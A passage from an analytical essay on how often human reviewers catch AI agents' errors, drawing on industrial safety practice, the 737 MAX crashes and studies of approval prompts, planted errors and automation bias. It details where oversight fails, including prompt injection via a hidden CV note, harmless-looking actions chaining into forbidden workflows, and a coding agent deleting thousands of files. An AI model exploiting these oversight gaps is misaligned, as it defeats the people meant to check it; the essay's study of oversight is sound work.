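The covariance is negative when the clerk does worse on the cases where the agent fails more often. Here the second term is about −0.48, which lowers 0.93 to 0.45.

Adding a second clerk helps less than it seems to. Two clerks who each independently miss 7 per cent of errors would together miss about one in 200. But if each catches only 40 per cent of the errors in hard cases, together they miss 36 per cent of those, and about a third of all the agent's failures still get through. Improving the agent can also help less than expected. A version that no longer fails on any easy refund has a 9 per cent lower failure rate, but the number of failures that get past the clerk falls only from 54.7 to 54.6.

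The correlation can also help the shop. A person may see at a glance that a date is in the wrong format, even though the agent gets it wrong every time. The covariance is then positive, and the clerk catches a larger share of the agent's failures than of planted ones. Nobody can tell in advance whether the covariance will be positive or negative, so the shop has to measure the catch rate on the agent's real failures.

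### How older industries limit the credit

Engineers in other fields have long had to decide how much risk reduction to credit to a person. They usually set a limit and require evidence for any claim above it.

#### Chemical plants and fuel depots

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Analysts start with an event that could lead to an accident, compare its frequency with a target, and work out how much the protective layers must reduce the risk. They express the result as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a layer doesn't work when needed. This corresponds to 1 − *d* × *r* in the formula above.

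HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with continued monitoring, may reduce this to one time in 100, but no lower. If a correct response prevents all the harm, the operator catches 90 per cent of failures in the typical case and 99 per cent in the best case. An agent that fails once in 100 actions could then cause harm once in 1,000 actions in the typical case and once in 10,000 in the best case. Reaching one in a million would require an operator who misses failures a hundred times less often than in HSE's best case.

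Suppose a faulty gauge would cause a fuel tank to overfill once in ten years, and the owner's target is once in 100,000 years. The protective layers together can fail at most once in 10,000 demands. If the owner counts on an operator who responds to an alarm nine times out of ten, the other layers can fail at most once in 1,000 demands. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts that investigators recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling after the Buncefield fuel depot disaster of 2005.

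HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets an owner claim, under comparatively light rules, that an alarm with an operator reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. An owner who claims more than that must treat the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as one safety system, and meet the stricter standard for such systems.

These figures don't transfer directly to a clerk who reviews an AI agent's output. The plant operator hears an alarm, but the clerk usually has to find a wrong refund without any warning. That suggests assuming the clerk's check removes less risk. But the clerk also works without the stress of an emergency and gets far more practice. HSE's one in ten is also a planning assumption, so it can't replace measuring how many errors the clerk catches.

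#### Nuclear power stations

Nuclear regulators limit how soon a plant can rely on its operators to respond to a fault. Under the British principles that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains, safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, and no operator should have to act during that period. The period begins when the plant shows the operator that something is wrong, while Western European regulators count from the fault itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

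Suppose a pump fails, an alarm sounds two minutes later, and emergency cooling has to begin within 50 minutes of the failure. The designers may count on the operator only from minute 32. If the operator then takes 15 minutes to open a valve, cooling begins in time, at minute 47. If it takes 25 minutes, cooling begins too late, and the designers have to automate the valve or install a larger water tank so that the plant can run longer without emergency cooling. Like the larger tank, the shop's one-day hold on refunds allows more time to act.

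ONR calls the 30-minute figure a design principle, and it doesn't come from a study of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms at once. During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system or try to restart one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly. A similar rule would suit the shop, letting the clerk refuse any refund but not lift the €50 cap.

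As an exception to this principle, ONR accepts that a crane driver may react in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already in control of the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop. A person on the loop who watches an AI agent and has a stop button also has a simple response available, but the credit for that person should be close to zero when failures are very fast. For example, the coding agent that deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds would have done much of its damage before even an attentive user understood what was happening.

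#### Cars

Car makers rate hazards under ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. They combine severity (S), exposure (E), which is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability (C), which is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. The result is an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. A report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA reproduces the scheme. For the most severe hazards, which may kill, it looks like this:

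| Exposure | Simply controllable (C1) | Normally controllable (C2) | Difficult or impossible to control (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | QM | QM | A |
| Low | QM | A | B |
| Medium | A | B | C |
| High | B | C | D |

Each step in ISO 26262's controllability rating changes the safety requirement by one level. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a rating of C2 means that at least 90 per cent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm. This is close to HSE's figure for operators, although HSE's figure is one person's chance of success rather than a share of all drivers. A hazard rated C2 therefore has a requirement only one level lower than a hazard drivers can do nothing about.

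The same report examines five hazards of lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Four of them require level B when the driver is supervising the car and level D when the driver is distracted. The fifth, in which the system steers too much, requires level D even with an attentive driver. NHTSA cites one study in which disengaged drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which drivers took around ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 278 metres in ten.

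When there is no driver, a safety analysis can no longer take credit for the driver's reaction. *Controllability and Driving Automation* notes that analysts must then either assume that nobody can control the hazard or depart from the standard. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the driver's reaction with measures of how well the vehicle's own fallback works and how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Several of them work for Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary with an interest in less rigid rules. Still, their proposal would give credit only if the vehicle did well on these measures.

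ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics but excludes the system's nominal performance, which leaves out a large class of AI failures. For example, a camera system that works as designed but mistakes a shadow for a lane marking would need a separate analysis.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what can happen when a safety assessment relies on human responses that haven't been shown to be reliable. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added MCAS, conventional flight-control software that did not use AI, to bring the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wings to the air. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading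 stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, lists four assumptions behind Boeing's assessment: pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could override it with the normal controls; they would need no exceptional skill or strength; they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls; and they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two steps below catastrophic.

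Boeing also tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the tests didn't include a faulty sensor, which in a real aircraft would set off other warnings. On the three flights the NTSB describes, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

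| Flight | Sensors disagreed by | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 people |
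| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered the first movement partly, then switched off the electric trim, but apparently switched it on again shortly before the crash | Crashed, killing 157 people |

The crews responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB, relying on preliminary accident reports, concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

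The simulator gave the wrong catch rate for the formula. The faulty sensor both triggered MCAS and produced alerts that made MCAS harder to recognise, so the pilots' difficulties were not independent of the machine's failure. A manager who plants errors only in easy refunds makes the same kind of mistake. The Ethiopian flight also shows why *r* matters. The crew found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

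The crew that landed safely contained the failure but did not remove the fault. The captain reported the alerts and a warning light to an engineer, but the sensor readings still differed by about 20° when the next crew took off. After that flight crashed, the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure, which told pilots to leave the electric trim switched off for the rest of the flight. Better instructions may raise the catch rate, but these did not raise it enough to prevent a second crash four months later.

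Boeing also assumed that the crew would respond correctly when it rated an unwanted MCAS movement "major", so the severity rating already included a catch rate that was not stated separately. That rating determined how strict the equipment requirements were. Under the certification rules described earlier, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had rated the hazard by what happened when pilots did not respond as expected, a design that depended on one sensor would have been very hard to justify. Analysts can avoid this problem by first rating a failure as if nobody will intervene, then giving the human check credit once, at a catch rate measured under the conditions the failure creates.

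## How often do people catch AI errors?

Researchers usually measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer stops. Published rates range from under one in ten to about three in four, so a shop that uses HSE's figure of nine in ten for its clerk is probably overestimating how many errors the clerk will stop.

### One dangerous command per tester

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default instead and published an experiment comparing the two. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester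 approved the command, which never ran either way.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. The automated check, a separate model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

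If people catch 13.6 per cent of errors, an agent that fails once in 100 actions still does harm about once in 116. If they catch 5 per cent, it does harm about once in 105.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the automated check caught, but only six (5 per cent) of the 116 that it missed. If the two checks had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. The same commands were hard for both, as with the difficult refunds in the earlier example, so adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

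The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply to other workplaces. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose database is at stake may read more carefully. But the testers also knew about the evaluation, which tends to make people more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so nobody could learn from a miss, and the early and late results come from different people. If hasty testers clicked through more prompts before the planted one arrived, some of the drop from 17 to 5 per cent reflects their haste rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which would show whether they were telling planted commands from harmless ones. Anthropic also sells the product, and the result supported a change that makes it more convenient.

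### Prompts and plans

In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts and reject 3 per cent. They reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent. The 97 per cent approval rate is more worrying given the experiment, in which testers late in a session rejected a dangerous command about as rarely as ordinary users reject commands in general.

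Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

People push back on plans much more than on prompts to approve a single command because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do before it starts, and users are the best judges of whether they want that. A prompt for a single command often shows far less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans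 and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the raw one-line commands that make up most approval prompts give them the least.

Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a different approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught an error. The 39 per cent shows that people engage with plans, but not that they judge them correctly. A good plan can also lead to a bad command, such as the €890 refund for an €89 lamp. This suggests that people can usefully review what an agent is trying to do, but that something else has to check whether each step does it.

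In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Perhaps those who use agents most hear of more incidents and approve more quickly, but knowing about the risk was clearly not enough to make them look closely. The answers are self-reported, so the true rate of quick approval may be higher.

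### Actions that go beyond the user's instructions

People did better in two smaller experiments in which harmful requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, and the 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. Some of the misses may have been deliberate. Thirty participants in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but 12 also let it read their private messages.

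*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. For example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and tool are both permitted, and only the file's history shows that the request breaks the user's rule. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which violated the instructions. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt blocked 45 per cent of the violations.

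In both experiments, participants knew that their job was to allow or refuse. But *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people ordinary work to do with an AI agent, such as choosing the best job applicant, without telling them to look for attacks. An attacker had compromised the agent, for instance through a hidden note in a CV. Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed anything wrong. Technical experts were more easily deceived in some tasks, because they trusted the agent's procedure and paid less attention to its output.

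### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure the effect of bad advice more precisely, because researchers know the right diagnosis and how often doctors reach it alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among the very experienced it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so even they rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly, either by following the suggestion or by making a different error.

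Training in AI didn't fully protect doctors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. In one group, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. That group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, after adjustment. If the errors account for the whole gap, the loss on the three affected cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

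In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease on their own, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions. But it fell when the AI was wrong, which the published counts imply happened in 92 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of these, about half, before they saw the AI's answer. Afterwards they were right in 31, which means they corrected about a third of the AI's errors.

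When physicians had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, the sources the AI cited made a large difference. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the more persuasive errors may also have been on harder questions.

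Not every study finds that experts follow bad advice. In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and by the trial's strict definition only 12 of those errors misled a pathologist. Pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong by themselves, so this doesn't give a catch rate, but it suggests that they deferred to the AI much less than the radiologists did. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors' notes showed no sign that they had copied the AI's assessments. This shows that the doctors worked independently, but the trial didn't plant errors, so it doesn't show how well they would catch a wrong assessment.

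### Overseers who knew about the bias

In all these experiments, the reviewer had to discover the error. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when reviewers know about the problem from the start. The study, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a trust game with money, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

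The researchers assigned the professionals to three groups. The first had no AI. The second got recommendations from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, and the third from a "generic" model, which favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

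The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. They showed no gender preference with the fair model and favoured men with the generic one. The generic model also led them to choose fewer Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues don't attribute this to automation bias. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by following either model completely. They overrode the models partly to suit their own preferences, so their oversight neither prevented discrimination nor preserved the models' accuracy. In interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override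 a recommendation. They lacked a reason to act on what they knew, and a better display of errors would not have given them one.

### Is a person with an AI better than either alone?

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, a small to moderate loss. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, such as spotting fake reviews, while creative tasks showed more promise.

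Combining people and AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. This makes sense, because someone who does a task better than the AI can often tell when it has gone wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI models now outperform people at many more tasks, so fewer reviewers are better than the AI they check.

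Later medical trials follow the same pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5 per cent of decisions, more than the 82.6 per cent for physicians using it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone, though the gain varied widely and the risk of publication bias was substantial. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues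 again found no automatic advantage for clinicians and AI together over the AI alone.

Human review can lower average accuracy and still reduce harm. If a clerk wrongly refuses 20 small refunds but stops one mistaken payment of €5,000, the shop makes more errors but saves money. Few of these experiments weight errors by the harm they do, so they are better evidence against reviewing everything than against reviewing a few severe cases.

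### Why people miss errors

#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. It differs from inattention. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had worked out their own answers and rated the AI's sources one by one, yet some still gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so it was reasonable for them to give weight to the eleventh, even though such trust does harm when the machine is wrong.

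*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with the AI when it is wrong.

#### Fading attention

Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. She drew on wartime and post-war research on radar watchkeeping. Approval prompts differ somewhat because each one requires a click, but clicking can become a habit.

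Anthropic's results suggest that fatigue doesn't explain most of the misses. Even if it caused the whole drop in the catch rate, from 17 to 5 per cent, testers who stayed fresh would still have missed 83 per cent of dangerous commands.

#### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen bags. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. After many images without a tool, they stopped searching sooner and needed more evidence before reporting one.

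If a clerk behaves in the same way, they will miss a larger share of failures as the agent improves. Suppose the agent goes from failing on one refund in ten to one in 100, and the clerk's miss rate rises from 16 to 30 per cent. Failures that reach customers then fall from 1.6 per cent of all refunds (0.1 × 0.16) to 0.3 per cent (0.01 × 0.30). That is about a fivefold reduction, although the agent's own failures fell tenfold.

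The experiments on AI errors mostly used far more errors than a reviewer would normally meet:

| Experiment | Share of cases with an error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, every action prompted | 39% | 60% |
| Dratsch's mammograms, after the first ten | 30% | 20% to 46%, by experience |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% |
| Anthropic | One command in a session | 14% |

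These studies differ in too many ways for the table to show how the rarity of errors affects detection. But if people in the first four studies respond to rarity as Wolfe's volunteers did, they would catch a smaller share of errors than the table shows if only one case in 100 contained an error.

#### Poor information

A reviewer who sees only "send report.csv to the auditor" can't know what the file contains, however alert they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, approval prompts didn't tell the user what the command would do. In another 80, actions ran without a prompt because the user had allowed them automatically. The two problems are connected, because people who can't understand the prompts have little reason to keep reading them.

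#### Time pressure

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide about permissions, argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, and that tool makers shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

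Neither study varied reviewing time alone, so neither shows how many more errors people would catch with a minute per case. The extra reviewing time is easier to estimate. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of the agent's actions. At those speeds, reviewing 1,000 refunds a day would take about four and a half hours with the prompt and almost eleven with the log.

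### Does supervising AI erode the skill it needs?

Bainbridge's main argument concerned industrial plants, where engineers automate a process because the machine controls it better than a person, then ask that person to make sure the machine is working. The operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine operation. But operators lose skill without practice, and they can quickly recall only the knowledge of the process that they use often. Operators of the first automated plants could draw on years of manual work, but Bainbridge pointed out that their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore require the most operator training, because operators step in least often.

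*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the first evidence on deskilling from AI in medicine. It compared colonoscopies that 19 highly experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

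The study was not designed to rule out other causes. The centres carried out many more examinations in the second period, and hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Even doctors using the AI in that period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent earlier. Since the AI should raise detection, something else had probably changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. A loss of skill could plausibly explain part of the drop, but the size of the drop is a poor estimate of any such loss.

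In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that, unlike the plants of 1983, AI models are often trained on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, this training may produce agents whose plans are easy to skim and hard to fault, which weakens the next round of review.

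Mitchell and her co-authors also answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They accept that better explanations and logs are necessary, but say these aren't enough, because a log doesn't help someone who has lost the skill to read it. To the objection that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, they reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules require oversight anyway.

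The paper's weak point is its evidence, which comes partly from developers' own accounts of losing concentration and from a brain-activity study of people writing essays. Neither measures whether people who have supervised agents for a year catch fewer errors than when they started. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats loss of skill as a long-term risk of doctors getting fewer chances to practise, not as a direct result of using AI. The shop could reduce that risk cheaply by having its clerk process some refunds from scratch each week. It could also test the clerk on the same kinds of planted errors each year and compare the results.

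### Remedies that researchers have tested

Better information has produced the largest measured gain. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups a different screen:

| What reviewers saw | Violations blocked | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
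| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed what the action would do given everything before it, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, but not whether this broke the rules. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Arranging them better may have added another 8 points, but with only 20 people per group, that difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people let through 7 of 30 with each of the last two screens. People who saw more information also refused legitimate requests more often, which the shop would have to count as a drawback.

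Showing people fewer prompts has not so far helped them catch more errors. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, no better than the 59.6 per cent in the group that saw all 18 prompts. A third group, which set its own rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, blocked only about 40 per cent. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two times in three. Fewer prompts might still help someone who faces hundreds a day, because a session of 18 actions is too short to cause much fatigue.

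Doctors using ChatGPT did better when they also saw cues about its reliability. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. A randomly assigned half also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three models from other families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the study tested both cues together, it can't show how much each contributed. The traffic light also fails when the other models share ChatGPT's mistake.

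Explanations from the AI system itself have a worse record. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't prevent this. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. The citations in Chanda and colleagues' study made physicians more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. An explanation written to support an answer makes it more convincing whether or not the answer is right. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their screens on a separate record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's own account.

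Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list another common proposal, which is to have reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI was wrong. They might have given up more if they hadn't committed first, but the study had no comparison group to test this. Warnings are not a reliable remedy either. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, and they recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are quick to verify. More than 90 per cent of the participants who perceived the risk said afterwards that they would be more careful, but this doesn't show that they would catch the next attack.

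Planting errors for reviewers to find is promising because it makes errors less rare. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest mixing known errors into an agent's output and giving reviewers a break or more training when they miss too many, but they report no measured gain. The best evidence comes from visual search, where Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets once they were rare again. Such practice also produces more false alarms, because it makes people more willing to report a target.

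If the shop planted 50 false refunds a day on top of the clerk's usual 1,000, the share of wrong ones would rise from 1 per cent to almost 6 per cent. The clerk's workload would grow by about 5 per cent, and the shop would have a continuous estimate of how many errors the clerk catches. The payment tool would need to recognise and block the planted refunds, because the clerk will approve some.

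## How has human supervision held up in everyday deployments?

An experiment on oversight usually ends when the reviewer approves or blocks the error. At work, an automatic test, a colleague or an opponent in court may still find what the reviewer missed. Work also brings conditions that the experiments left out, such as hundreds of requests arriving within a few minutes. To compare deployments, we can ask the same four things about each:

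- How easily can someone see an error?
- How far can people reverse its effects?
- How long does the person have to decide?
- How many cases does each person handle, on average and at the busiest moment?

### Mammography screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could select which examinations need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard method.

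In the AI group, a commercial system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. A radiologist read every examination, so no woman was cleared on a low score alone.

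The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
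| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do and that screening detected 29 per cent more cancers. If the 44 per cent refers to the number of readings, the average examination had about 1.12 readings instead of two, so roughly one in eight examinations went to a second radiologist.

The trial was designed to show that the AI method was not much worse, defined as at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the method met that standard. But the difference could easily be due to chance, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12 per cent overstates the result.

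The higher sensitivity is better established, but it also needs careful interpretation. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The sensitivities imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Most of the gain therefore comes from the 80 or so additional cancers found at screening, and only a little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have made the woman ill, and treating those does harm.

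Mammography looks poorly suited to human supervision on two of the four questions, because a radiologist who misses a tumour sees nothing wrong at the time and the patient can't get back the lost months. But the radiologist doesn't have to answer within seconds, and the AI reduced the number of readings instead of adding a stream of approvals. The radiologists also had to examine the images themselves rather than accept or reject a finished diagnosis. The AI's suggestions may have misled some of them, as wrong suggestions did in Dratsch's experiment, but not often enough to make screening worse overall. The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it doesn't show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors.

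### Coding assistants

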